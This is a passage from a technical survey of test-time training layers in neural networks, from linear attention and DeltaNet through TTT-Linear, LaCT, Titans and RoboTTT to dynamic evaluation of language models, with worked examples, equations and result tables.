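
Linear attention adds the two products:

W = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8)

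Looking up the first key returns 3.6 instead of 3. Looking up the second returns 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.8 instead of 1. Each lookup also returns 0.6 of the other token's value, an error called *interference*.

Online gradient descent, the token-by-token update described above, uses the latest weights for each gradient. With a step size of ½, the first token gives W = (3, 0). The model then predicts 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for the second key, which is too high by 0.8, and the update corrects that error:

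W = (3, 0) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, −0.64)

Looking up the second key now returns exactly 1.0, the correct value, and looking up the first returns 2.52. Because the keys overlap, the correction for the new token also changed the value returned for the older key, which is a form of *forgetting*. The total error is much smaller than with linear attention.

The weights (3, −1) would recall both values exactly, so the memory has enough capacity. Repeated passes over the two tokens would bring W closer to these weights, but the layer processes each token only once. Full attention can return nearly the correct values. If Q makes the queries ten times as long as the keys, the softmax gives the matching token 98% of the weight, and the lookups return 2.96 and 1.04.

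The memory in linear attention fills up when there are more tokens than dimensions. Lookups are free of interference only if the keys are at right angles to each other, and a space of d dimensions has at most d such directions. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) tested this by giving linear attention a list of random key–value pairs and then asking it to retrieve one of the values. With 64-dimensional keys, errors began to build up at about 60 pairs.

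### Chunks and the dual form

Online gradient descent is slow on modern hardware because each gradient needs the weights that the previous token produced. Batch gradient descent can compute the gradients in parallel, since they all use W₀, but the state is then effectively only one step from W₀.

Sun and colleagues compromised by dividing the sequence into *chunks* of b tokens. All the gradients in a chunk use the weights from the end of the previous chunk, so the hardware can compute them at the same time. Each token's state still includes the sum of the gradients from earlier tokens in its chunk, but each of those gradients is computed without the updates from the others. If the two tokens in the example fell into the same chunk and W started at zero, the layer would recall 3.6 and 2.8, as linear attention does.

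Smaller chunks gave lower perplexity but ran more slowly, so Sun and colleagues chose chunks of 16 tokens. A sequence of 2,048 tokens then needs 128 successive updates instead of 2,048.

Chunks alone did not make the layer fast. The gradient for one token is a d × d matrix, where d is the length of the key, and a straightforward program builds a separate matrix for each token. Graphics processors and Google's TPU chips are much better at one large matrix multiplication than at many small products. The *dual form* gets the same outputs without ever building the separate gradients. For a linear model, let the columns of A, Y and B hold the keys, values and queries of one chunk, and let W₀ be the weights at its start. The prediction errors are E = W₀A − Y. The weights at the end of the chunk are

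W_b = W₀ − 2ηEAᵀ

and the outputs for all its tokens are

Z = W₀B − 2ηE · mask(AᵀB)

The product AᵀB contains the inner product of every key with every query. The mask sets an entry to zero when the key comes after the query, so no token can use later tokens. The calculation inside a chunk therefore resembles attention.

The dual form adds about b²d operations to the roughly bd² that the update already needs. With chunks of 16 and keys a few hundred numbers long, this addition is small, and training ran more than five times faster on the TPUs. The same method works when f has several nonlinear layers. It doesn't help when a model generates text, because the model must produce each token before it can process the next.

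### From linear attention to TTT-Linear

Sun and colleagues built two versions of the layer. In *TTT-Linear*, the small model is a single matrix. In *TTT-MLP*, it is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer four times as wide as its input. In both, f adds its input to a normalised version of the model's output, which keeps the inner loop stable. The outer loop also learns W₀ and a formula that sets the step size for each token.

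The table follows the path from linear attention to TTT-Linear in a model with 125 million parameters. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change | Perplexity | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 15.91 | – |
| Improved version, without its normaliser and feature expansion | 15.23 | −0.68 |
| The same layer written as a TTT layer | 15.23 | 0 |
| Learned W₀ | 15.27 | +0.04 |
| Normalisation and added input in f | 14.05 | −1.22 |
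| Chunks of 16 tokens instead of one batch of 2,048 | 12.35 | −1.70 |
| Learned step size | 11.99 | −0.36 |
| Surrounding network taken from Mamba | 11.09 | −0.90 |

The third row confirms the first theorem in practice. Chunking, which lets later gradients correct earlier ones, brought the largest single gain, about a third of the total. Learning W₀ made perplexity slightly worse, but the later versions would not train stably without it. Some of the improvement does not come from test-time training, because the first step only refines linear attention and the last borrows Mamba's surrounding network, which includes convolutions that mix neighbouring tokens. The size of each difference depends on the order in which the changes were added, and Sun and colleagues tested only one order.

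### Comparison with Mamba and Transformers

The main comparison plots perplexity against the computation used in training, for models at four sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The text came from the Pile, a public collection of documents, and from its subset of books.

With 2,000 tokens of context on the Pile, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the Transformer performed about equally. TTT-MLP had lower perplexity than TTT-Linear at every model size, but its extra computation offset the advantage. With 8,000 tokens, both TTT layers were clearly better than Mamba. The Transformer still had good perplexity for its size, but it needed far more computation.

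On books, Mamba did slightly better than TTT-Linear at 2,000 tokens, but both TTT layers did better than Mamba at 32,000. The TTT layers' perplexity also kept falling along a 32,000-token text, as the Transformer's did. When Sun and colleagues gave the two TTT layers equal computation, TTT-MLP was worse than TTT-Linear on short contexts and better on long ones, as one would expect if a larger memory helps only when there is enough to store in it. The Transformer in that test was trained on short texts before long ones, as is usual, and used 2.8 times as much computation at test time as the others.

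The largest models in these experiments were small even for 2024, and the comparisons used perplexity, which is a poor measure of whether a model can find one particular fact many pages back. Training from scratch on very long sequences also made every method worse beyond some length, and that length grew with model size.

Speed was the limitation Sun and colleagues stressed most. With 2,000 tokens of context, a training step took 0.27 seconds with TTT-Linear and 0.30 seconds with the Transformer. At test time, as the context lengthened, the time per token stayed roughly constant for the TTT layers and grew steadily for the Transformer. But TTT-MLP ran much more slowly than expected from its number of arithmetic operations. They wrote that using neural networks as states could still take substantial wall-clock time even after their improvements, and that it was unclear whether any version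 would overcome this or offer enough benefit to justify it. Later work has tried much larger chunks, and Tandon and colleagues replaced key-value binding with the next-token loss.

### Fast weights and DeltaNet

The idea of storing memories in quickly changing weights goes back to the 1980s, but the early systems did not learn how to change those weights. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) trained one network, with ordinary slow weights, to produce weight changes for a second, fast network at every time step. He presented the system again in 1992 in *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, as an alternative to recurrent networks.

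In one experiment, the networks had to remember where a car was parked. The fast network had one input meaning "where is my car?" and an output for each of three parking slots, so it had only three weights. The slow network briefly received a signal for the chosen slot, along with random distracting inputs, and had to change those weights so that the fast network would later give the right answer. It learned to do this within 6,000 time steps. Schmidhuber argued that storing memory in weights could be efficient because a network has many more weights than units.

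He also proposed a way to specify the changes with fewer numbers. The slow network produces one number for each unit of the fast network, and the change to a connection is the product of the numbers for the two units it connects. Linear attention does the same when it adds the product of a value and a key to its state. Schlag and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the two methods are equivalent, apart from a normalising factor.

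They also addressed interference. Their *DeltaNet* looks up the current key before it writes, and stores only a fraction β of the difference between the new value and what it found:

W_t = W_{t−1} + β(v_t − W_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ

The update is a gradient step on the squared error of key-value binding, with a step size β between 0 and 1 that the network computes from each token. The online update in the worked example is the case β = 1. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* that when β = 1 and the key has length 1, the update erases what the state held along the key's direction, leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged, and writes the new value.

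On WikiText-103, a collection of long Wikipedia articles, this rule lowered test perplexity from 33.0 to 31.5 in the larger of two configurations, compared with 29.6 for a Transformer. When the memory was carried through the text without being reset, linear attention's perplexity rose above 260, while DeltaNet's was 29.4. A Transformer variant scored 65.5 with the same amount of memory and 25.5 with about 48 times as much.

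The first DeltaNet had to train token by token. Yang and colleagues found a way to compute exactly the same updates in parallel, but the method requires the update to be linear in W, so it doesn't work for an MLP. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 16.87 on a Wikipedia text, against 17.06 for Mamba and 16.85 for a Transformer. On a test of exact recall that involves extracting facts from the raw code of web pages, DeltaNet's accuracy was 49.5%, against 66.6% for the Transformer and 41.4% for Mamba. Adding two full-attention layers to DeltaNet raised its accuracy to 71.0%.

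Many recent recurrent layers fit the same pattern. The table gives four of the update rules that Irie and Gershman collected, each with a loss that the rule reduces by a gradient step. The number λ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole state at every token, so old content fades even if it doesn't conflict with the new content.

| Layer | New state | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | W + vkᵀ | −v · Wk |
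| Mamba 2 | λW + vkᵀ | −v · Wk + ½(1 − λ)‖W‖² |
| DeltaNet | W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ | ½‖v − Wk‖² |
| Gated DeltaNet | λW + β(v − λWk)kᵀ | ‖v − λWk‖²/2λ + (1 − λ)‖W‖²/2β |

All four keep a matrix as their state. In tests by Tandon and colleagues on models with 3 billion parameters, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell further behind full attention as the context grew to 128,000 tokens.

Learning K, V and Q was already known before 2024, as was taking a gradient step on key-value binding. TTT-Linear is equivalent to DeltaNet without its normalisation and added input and with chunks of one token. Sun and colleagues claim that their contribution is a practical framework in which any neural network can serve as the state. Irie and Gershman note that the older idea of fast weights allowed deeper networks in principle, but practical versions nearly always used a single layer.

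### Does the layer really remember by learning?

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, dispute the usual description of a TTT layer, that it stores keys and values by training and then retrieves them with queries. They retrained two later layers, LaCT and ViTTT, with the inner step reversed, so that each update made the small model worse at predicting values from keys. The perplexity of a LaCT language model fell from 16.43 to 16.19, and ViTTT's image classification accuracy rose from 79.34% to 79.61%. Using the key in place of the query also changed little. Extra inner steps at test time lowered the inner loss but made the results worse.

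They explain this with a theorem. If the last layer of f is linear and has no constant term, the output always has the form

z_t = (W₀ + Σ_{s≤t} v̂_s φ_s(k_s)ᵀ) φ_{t+1}(q_t)

where φ_s stands for the earlier layers of f as they were when token s arrived, and v̂_s comes from the inner gradient. That is the form of linear attention, with learned transformations of the key, value and query. Reversing the step flips the sign of v̂, and the outer loop can adapt to that.

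The reversal experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Both layers use the dot-product loss −v · f(k), and reversing a step on that loss is the same as changing the sign of v. The outer loop learns V, so it can learn −V instead, and the reversed model could do everything the original could. This is not true of squared error. In the two-token example, reversed steps give lookups of −4.68 and −4.6. Even with their signs flipped, these are further from 3 and 1 than linear attention's 3.6 and 2.8, because each reversed step amplifies the interference it should remove. Liu and colleagues did not test TTT-Linear, which uses squared error.

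The theorem also covers DeltaNet. The final state in the example, (2.52, −0.64), equals 3 times the first key minus 0.8 times the second, so it can be written as linear attention with values of 3 and −0.8. This form hides the fact that the layer had to read its own memory to compute −0.8.

In a second, more convincing set of experiments, Liu and colleagues removed LaCT's special features one at a time until only linear attention was left, and perplexity rose only from 16.43 to 16.80. The best version, at 15.93, kept most of the features but updated only the last layer of f. Training a deeper model inside the layer therefore did not help LaCT on text, although it helped slightly in generating new views of a scene.

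This seems to conflict with the ablation of Sun and colleagues, in which moving away from linear attention helped a great deal. The loss may explain part of the difference. When f is linear, the gradient of the dot-product loss does not depend on W, so splitting the sequence into chunks has no effect. With squared error, each chunk can correct errors left by the previous one. The LaCT language models also contain sliding-window attention layers, which handle nearby tokens and leave less for the memory to do.

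## Larger chunks and uses in images, 3D scenes and robots

The layers that Sun and colleagues built in 2024 update their small model every 16 tokens, which leaves a GPU idle most of the time. In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that such layers often run below 5% of a GPU's peak speed. Their layer, LaCT (large-chunk test-time training), updates every 2,048 tokens or more and reaches up to 70%. Liu and colleagues later reduced LaCT to linear attention.

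### Why small chunks waste a GPU

A GPU has to load numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Suppose the small model's weights form an h × h matrix and a chunk has b tokens. Multiplying the two takes 2h²b arithmetic operations and moves 2h² + 4hb bytes, so the number of operations per byte is

r = 2h²b / (2h² + 4hb) = hb / (h + 2b)

An H100, a common GPU for AI, can do about 290 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. With h = 768, a chunk of 16 tokens gives r ≈ 15 operations per byte, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. A chunk of 2,048 tokens gives r ≈ 323, so memory speed is no longer the main limit. Custom code can avoid some of the loading by keeping small weights on the chip, but this doesn't work for large nonlinear models, whose parts must exchange results.

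Large chunks have a cost. The layer adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a chunk, so it loses their order, and no token can retrieve anything from its own chunk through the memory. LaCT therefore pairs the memory with attention. On text, it handles each chunk as follows:

1. The small model answers the chunk's queries with the weights it had at the end of the previous chunk.
2. Sliding-window attention, with a window at least as long as a chunk, covers the most recent tokens.
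3. The layer adds the two results, then updates the small model on the chunk's keys and values.

With chunks of 2,048 tokens, for example, token 5,000 receives information about tokens 1 to 4,096 from the memory and tokens 2,953 to 5,000 from attention. If the memory were updated on a chunk before it was read, tokens early in the chunk would receive information about later ones, which a model that predicts the next token must not have.

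Updating rarely also makes it practical to use an update that takes more computation. For each weight matrix, the layer takes the summed gradient g, which factors as g = USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions of change and S holds their strengths. Muon, an optimiser developed for ordinary training, replaces g with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes their strengths about equal. The layer subtracts the result from the weights and rescales them to a fixed length so that they can't grow without limit. The amount of computation Muon takes does not depend on the chunk's length. At h = 768, Muon takes less computation than processing the tokens only when a chunk has more than about 1,300 of them.

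The efficiency also allows a larger memory. In the largest version, the weights that change make up 40% of the model, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier designs.

### Finding facts in long texts

Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 760 million and 3 billion parameters on sequences of 32,768 tokens, and gave the recurrent layers they compared against the same sliding window. One test measures whether a model can retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. The table shows the larger models' accuracy on this test, averaged over three versions, and their training speed.

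| Model | 4K tokens, % | 8K, % | 16K, % | 32K, % | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full attention | 99.5 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 4,100 |
| Gated linear attention | 99.3 | 53.0 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 5,000 |
| DeltaNet | 96.9 | 74.5 | 48.6 | 28.4 | 5,100 |
| LaCT with momentum | 97.1 | 78.5 | 55.3 | 40.6 | 4,900 |
| LaCT with Muon | 98.1 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 48.0 | 4,300 |

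LaCT with Muon was the best of the recurrent models from 8,000 tokens on, but at 32,000 tokens it found only about half as much as full attention. It also trained just 5% faster than full attention at that length, although this advantage should grow on longer texts. In the smaller models, it was only slightly ahead of DeltaNet at 32,000 tokens, with 35.1% against 33.5%.

Large chunks alone make text prediction worse. With a linear memory the same size as that of gated linear attention, LaCT predicted text worse than gated linear attention. It did better only with a larger, nonlinear memory and Muon. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the layer computes all gradients from the weights at the start of the chunk but still updates its state token by token.

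### Rendering a scene from a new angle

Photos of a scene have no natural order, so large chunks suit them better. In novel view synthesis, a model receives photos of a static scene with the camera position of each, and must render the scene from a new position. LaCT treats all the photos as one chunk. Each layer updates its small model once, and the updated weights then stay fixed while the network renders any number of views.

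The network has 312 million parameters, of which 84 million change. It processed 48 photos of an object, about 197,000 tokens, in 1.4 seconds and then rendered 38.7 images per second. A version with full attention took 16.1 seconds and rendered 2.3 per second. Quality was nearly the same, at 39.1 decibels against 39.3 on the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how closely the pixels match. A network that compressed the photos into 4,096 tokens with attention rendered almost as fast as LaCT, but in a comparison at a lower resolution it scored 33.7 against LaCT's 37.6.

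The longest test used 128 photos of a real scene, a little over a million tokens. PSNR rose from 24.7 with 16 photos to 28.9 with all 128. The usual alternative, 3D Gaussian splatting, fits a cloud of coloured blobs to each scene separately, which typically takes tens of minutes. LaCT beat it with few photos and remained competitive up to 128. LaCT made one update on the whole set, so the test shows that it can compress a million tokens at once, but not that a memory lasts through hundreds of successive updates.

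Zhang and colleagues also put LaCT into a video generator with 14 billion parameters and used it on clips of about 56,000 tokens. The modified model scored 79.5% on a standard video benchmark, compared with 81.4% for the original, which generates all the frames of a clip together.

Others have since extended the design for 3D scenes. *tttLRM* (2026) accepts up to 64 photos and converts the updated weights into Gaussian splats, so ordinary graphics software can use the result. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) handles scenes that change over time and keeps a second set of *anchor weights* as a stable reference for the updates. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the layers of a network share one memory instead of each having its own, which improved both view synthesis and language modelling without increasing memory size.

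### Titans: momentum and forgetting

LaCT's version of momentum comes from *Titans* (2025), a Google design that also trains a small model on keys and values as it reads. It adds two terms to the update of the 2024 layers:

S_t = μ_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

W_t = (1 − α_t) W_{t−1} + S_t

The network computes μ, η and α, each between 0 and 1, from the input. When the memory predicts a token's value badly, the gradient is large, and the design treats the token as surprising. Momentum, S, carries part of that surprise forward, so the memory also stores the tokens that follow, even if they are predictable. The factor 1 − α shrinks the old weights at every step, as λ does in Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet.

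In the reported results for the hardest version of a test like the one above, with 16,000 tokens, Titans' memory alone found the hidden item 80.6% of the time, and a version combined with attention found it 95.2% of the time. The 2024 test-time training layer, Mamba 2 and DeltaNet all scored zero.

There is less independent evidence. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the system because there was no public code and the description was ambiguous in places. They tested it on filling in masked words, forecasting time series and recommending products. Adding the memory consistently gave better results than attention alone, but the full system did not always beat established methods, which they attributed to how it divides the input into chunks. These tasks do not test the retrieval scores.

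*TNT* (2025) reports that these memories become sensitive to the chunk size used in training. It therefore trains them in two stages, first with a design that runs quickly in parallel and then briefly with the small chunks the model will use after release.

Tests of momentum inside LaCT gave mixed results. In the 760-million-parameter models, average retrieval accuracy at 32,000 tokens was 9.8% with plain gradient descent and 33.1% with momentum. But a version with momentum and twice as much memory scored 7.7%, so these scores can vary widely between similar models. When Liu and colleagues removed momentum from a simplified LaCT that still used Muon's operation, perplexity improved slightly, from 16.12 to 15.97. They expected their theorem to cover Titans too, but had no implementation of it to test.

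### Memorising, or linear attention?

Besides reversing the updates, Liu and colleagues compared the keys and queries inside a LaCT network for view synthesis and found that they occupy different regions. The small model is therefore trained on one kind of input and queried with another, which would make retrieval poor. Treating the layer as linear attention can also speed it up. If only the last layer of the small model changes and its weights are not rescaled, the updates are simple sums that a GPU can compute in parallel. This made the memory layer up to four times faster and training overall 1.19 times faster.

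In response to the reversal experiment, Hu (2026) proved in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* that, under the dot-product loss, reversed updates can produce the same outputs as ordinary ones. Hu also trained a small classifier with squared error, which lacks this symmetry, and it reached 79.5% accuracy with ordinary updates and 70.4% with reversed ones.

He then altered the updates of two trained TTT-Linear models, without retraining them, and measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

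| Change to the inner updates | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction removed from the gradient | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| No updates at all | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Updates reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

The large loss from stopping the updates does not settle the dispute, because linear attention would also fail if its state never changed. Removing the prediction is more informative, because squared error corrects old content by subtracting what the memory already predicts. This change raised perplexity by only about 3%. However, the altered model is still not plain linear attention, because TTT-Linear normalises its prediction before computing the error, which makes the rest of the gradient depend on the current weights. The test used a single book that the models may have seen in training, and included no facts that change partway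 through.

Hu worked out how the simplest correcting rule handles a changed fact. Suppose a memory starts empty and writes an old value to a key r times and then a new value r times, with step size η. The amount by which its answer favours the new value, on a scale where 1 means complete replacement, is

(1 − q) / √(1 + q²), where q = (1 − η)^r

With η = 1, one write replaces the old value completely. With η = 0.01, it takes about 80 writes to reach 0.5. Adding values without correction never favours the new one. These figures don't transfer directly to TTT-Linear, because it uses normalisation and chunks, but they show that a rule that can in principle correct errors may still do so slowly.

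Part of the disagreement is about words. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) adopts a framework called *test-time regression*, which treats all these layers, including linear attention with its crude fitting method, as ways of fitting a function from keys to values. Under this framework, a layer can be called linear attention and also be said to learn from its context. The remaining dispute is whether a better fitting method or a more complex function improves results enough to justify the extra computation. For LaCT on text, most of the evidence from Liu and colleagues suggests that it doesn't, but the results for images and robots are different.

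### Six findings on images

In *ViT³*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the attention in a small vision Transformer with test-time training layers. They tested these choices one at a time, training each version to classify ImageNet photos. The starting version used a two-layer MLP, the dot-product loss and a single update on the whole image, and scored 78.9%. They drew six conclusions.

1. The inner loss must let the outer loop adjust the values. The outer loop learns V from how a change in the value would alter the inner gradient. With absolute error, that gradient depends only on whether the prediction is too high or too low, so a small change in the value usually has no effect. Accuracy was 76.5% with absolute error and 79.2% with squared error.
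2. One update on the whole image is enough. Splitting the image into four successive chunks lowered accuracy to 78.1%. Three passes over the image raised it to 79.2%, but cut speed by 40%, and training with four passes diverged.
3. A large inner learning rate of 1.0 works well. Smaller rates changed the weights too little, and much larger ones made training unstable.
4. A wider small model helps. Making the hidden layer four times as wide raised accuracy to 79.6%, again at a cost in speed.
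5. A deeper one does not. Accuracy was 79.1% with one layer and 77.5% with three, which Han and colleagues attribute to difficulty in training deep models this way.
6. Convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches, suit images. A light version of this operation gave the best accuracy, 80.1%, and ran slightly faster than the starting version.

The second finding is the opposite of Sun and colleagues' result on text, where small chunks brought the largest gain. Han and colleagues explain that successive chunks impose an order, which text has but images lack. The loss may also matter, because their chunk test used the dot-product loss, which has no error term for later chunks to correct.

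The final model, ViT³, combines a convolution with a gated linear layer as its small model. It matched or beat other models whose computation grows in proportion to image size, including versions of Mamba and linear attention, on classification, image generation, object detection and segmentation. It narrowed but did not close the gap with the best vision Transformers. When Liu and colleagues reduced its layer to linear attention, ImageNet accuracy was 79.54%, compared with 79.34% for the full version. Using a convolution therefore seems to matter more than the details of the inner training.

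### TTT3R: a learning rate for each piece of a 3D scene

*TTT3R* (2025) applies the idea to a model that already exists. CUT3R reads a stream of images and keeps its estimate of the 3D scene in a fixed set of vectors, the *state tokens*. Its accuracy falls on long streams. As *Info3R* (2026) explains, CUT3R replaces the whole state at each image with a new version Ŝ_t, whereas TTT3R moves only part of the way:

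S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (Ŝ_t − S_{t−1})

Each state token has its own β between 0 and 1, which acts as a learning rate. TTT3R computes it from how well that token's query matches the keys of the new image, using attention scores that CUT3R already produces. If a number in the state is 10 and the value computed from the new image is 4, CUT3R changes the number to 4, while TTT3R with β = 0.1 changes it to 9.4. An image that matches poorly therefore changes the state only a little. Han and colleagues report that the method improves camera position estimates twofold.

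TTT3R is test-time training only by analogy, because its state consists of tokens rather than weights and the program computes no loss or gradient. Its success supports the idea that a memory should control how far each input can change it, but provides little evidence about whether gradient descent is the best way to do so.

### Robots with minutes of memory

Most robot models compute their next movement from only the current camera images or a few recent ones. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) gave NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 a memory of 8,000 time steps, more than four minutes, by adding a test-time training layer to each of the 16 layers that generate its movements. Attention handles the information within one time step, and the new layers carry information between steps. The small model inside each new layer is a two-layer MLP trained with squared error. A learned gate starts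 close to zero, so at first the new layers barely change the robot's existing behaviour.

Calculating gradients through thousands of steps would need too much memory, so training divides each sequence into segments. The changing weights pass from one segment to the next, but gradients do not. The time needed to choose a movement does not grow with the length of the history.

The researchers compared four policies on assembly tasks with a two-armed robot. The *one past frame* policy is GR00T with one earlier observation added, and the Gated DeltaNet policy replaces the test-time training layers with that linear memory. The table shows how many attempts succeeded completely.

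| Policy | Toy car | Electrical circuit | Ten-stage robot toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| GR00T, current step only | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T, one past frame | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

In total, RoboTTT succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts and the single-step policy in 6. RoboTTT's average score for partial completion was 79%, compared with 42% for the single-step policy. The two successes on the ten-stage task, which takes about five minutes, are too few to give a reliable rate. The single-step policy often confused stages that look alike, and after missing a screw it moved on as though it had succeeded. After a miss, RoboTTT raised the arm, realigned the drill and tried again.

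Pre-training on longer contexts raised scores substantially. In a separate comparison across the three tasks, the average score was 43.9% after pre-training with contexts of 1,000 steps and 71.5% with 8,000, while the best policy with a short history scored 45.6%. Gated DeltaNet did not improve with longer contexts. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its lack of gradient descent, but Irie and Gershman showed that its underlying rule is a gradient step on a loss. RoboTTT's nonlinear memory may be the more relevant difference. A version of RoboTTT whose small model was linear beat GR00T on the toy car task but scored 27% lower than the MLP version. An MLP also usually has more weights than a single matrix, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of capacity.

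In one further test, the robot watched a video of a person assembling a circuit in an arrangement absent from its training, then had to build the same circuit. RoboTTT succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and Gated DeltaNet in none. In another test, a person removed a part that the robot had already fitted. RoboTTT put it back in 33 of 40 attempts, Gated DeltaNet in 31 and the single-step policy in 21, so the type of long memory made little difference here.

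Jiang and colleagues also trained the robot on its own mistakes, using recordings of attempts in which a person took over whenever it went wrong. Normal practice is to train on the corrections and discard the errors. The researchers let the errors update the changing weights too, but trained the robot to imitate only the corrections, so that it learned what to do after a failure. This improved scores on the toy car by 36% for RoboTTT and 29% for Gated DeltaNet, compared with an average of 13% for the two when trained on corrections alone.

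The main drawback is that training takes more computing resources as the context grows. Later work combines the two kinds of memory that the video methods used. In *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026), an explicit memory stores part of the history, and the changing weights learn to supply what it leaves out. The weights change once each time the robot plans a movement, then stay fixed while it refines that plan.

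## Language models that keep training on the text they read

LaCT and RoboTTT train small models inside their layers, on targets that the layers compute. A language model can do something simpler and continue its ordinary next-token training on the text it has read, because the next token in the text serves as the label.

### Dynamic evaluation

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, used a recurrent network for speech recognition and kept training it during a single pass through the test text. If a new person's name keeps turning up in that text, a fixed model gives it a tiny probability every time. They argued that a network's activations change too quickly to hold such long-term information, so it should be stored in the weights. Because the network represents related words in similar ways, frequent use of "dog" can also make "cat"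 more likely.

On newspaper sentences, the updates lowered the perplexity of a mixture of three networks from 151 to 128, but the share of wrongly recognised words fell only from 11.6% to 11.3%. On a second test set, updating raised the error of a combined system from 15.5% to 16.3%. Mikolov and colleagues attributed this to the sentences in that set not being consecutive.

The method became known as *dynamic evaluation*. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, improved it by computing each gradient over a short segment of text, such as five words, and by adding a pull towards the trained weights W₀. After the model has predicted segment s_i, the update is

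W_i = W_{i−1} − η∇ℓ(s_i) + λ(W₀ − W_{i−1})

The last term makes older updates fade, which suits text that changes topic. They also scaled each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient on the training data. On a collection of newspaper articles, the 2010 version of the method lowered the perplexity of a standard recurrent network from 85.6 to 76.2, and the improved version to 71.7.

Attention already lets a Transformer pick up the style and vocabulary of a text, so updating its weights as it reads might have added little or nothing. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, found that the updates still helped, lowering perplexity from 18.1 to 16.4 on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. The gains were smaller than on weaker models. On a character-level test, the updates cut the loss of a recurrent network by 13% and that of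 a Transformer by 5%.

Dynamic evaluation barely improves some recent models. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) tested it on two Qwen models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, which contain Gated DeltaNet layers, and the loss improved by less than 1% at every learning rate. Saka attributes this to those layers already making the adjustment that a gradient step would add. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, improved by 8% to 20%.

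Dynamic evaluation also makes a model much slower. *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (Clark, Guu and colleagues, 2022) found that it cut a Transformer's speed from 1,575 tokens per second to 510. Each text needs its own copy of the changing weights, so a server that handles many texts at once needs far more memory.

### A model that nobody prepared for updates

Dynamic evaluation has the same mismatch as the 2020 image method, because ordinary training prepares weights for use as they stand. For a text of T tokens, it looks for the W₀ that minimises

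(1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t(W₀)

where ℓ_t is the loss on token t. But a model that updates after every token uses W₀ only for the first prediction. The loss it actually incurs is

(1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

and the W₀ that minimises the first expression need not minimise the second.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and half of all documents are of type A, with loss ½w², while the other half are of type B, with loss 2(w − 1)². Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which gives w = 0.8 and an average loss of 0.20. One gradient step on a document, with a learning rate of 0.2, then moves w to 0.64 for type A or 0.96 for type B, and the average loss falls to 0.104.

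Starting from w = 0.2 works well even though the average loss before any update is 0.65. One step moves w to 0.16 for type A or 0.84 for type B, which cuts the average loss to 0.032. The loss is steeper for type B, so updates on a type B document correct the weight quickly. The starting point can therefore stay close to the optimum for type A, where correction is slow.

Clark and colleagues had tested this kind of preparation on real text. They added a small *fast weight layer* after a Transformer's last attention layer and updated only that layer and the output layer. They also ran these updates during training, so the outer loop could adjust the fast weight layer to benefit from them. Because the updates come after all the attention, the program can compute the gradients for all tokens in parallel, and the summed updates take the form of linear attention. The extra layer slowed the model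 by less than 20%. The table gives perplexity on the WikiText-103 validation set.

| Method | Sparse Transformer | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 25.1 | 17.3 |
| Fast weight layer, updates at test time only | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| Fast weight layer, updates in training too | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Dynamic evaluation of the whole model | 22.4 | 15.8 |

Updating the layer lowered the sparse Transformer's perplexity by 1.0 without preparation and by 2.7 with it. The 2.7 reduction matched that from updating every weight in an unprepared model. The layer helped most on rare words and towards the end of long texts. It made predictions slightly worse the first time a word appeared, but about 70% of the tokens were repeats.

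In early experiments by Clark and colleagues, the benefit of an added layer shrank as models grew, and they thought it was unlikely to improve a model the size of GPT-3 by much. Tandon and colleagues took up the idea three years later and found that on larger models the changing weights had to sit between the attention layers, not after them.

### A Transformer without attention

Tandon and colleagues call their method TTT-E2E, for end-to-end. They introduced it with a deliberately limited model, a two-block Transformer with no attention layers, which can use only the current token to predict the next one. After "the cat", it predicts the next token from "cat" alone.

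Updating its weights as it reads gives the model a memory. It first predicts the word after "the", compares its prediction with the true word, "cat", and takes a gradient step. It then predicts the third word from "cat" with the changed weights, which hold some information about the first word.

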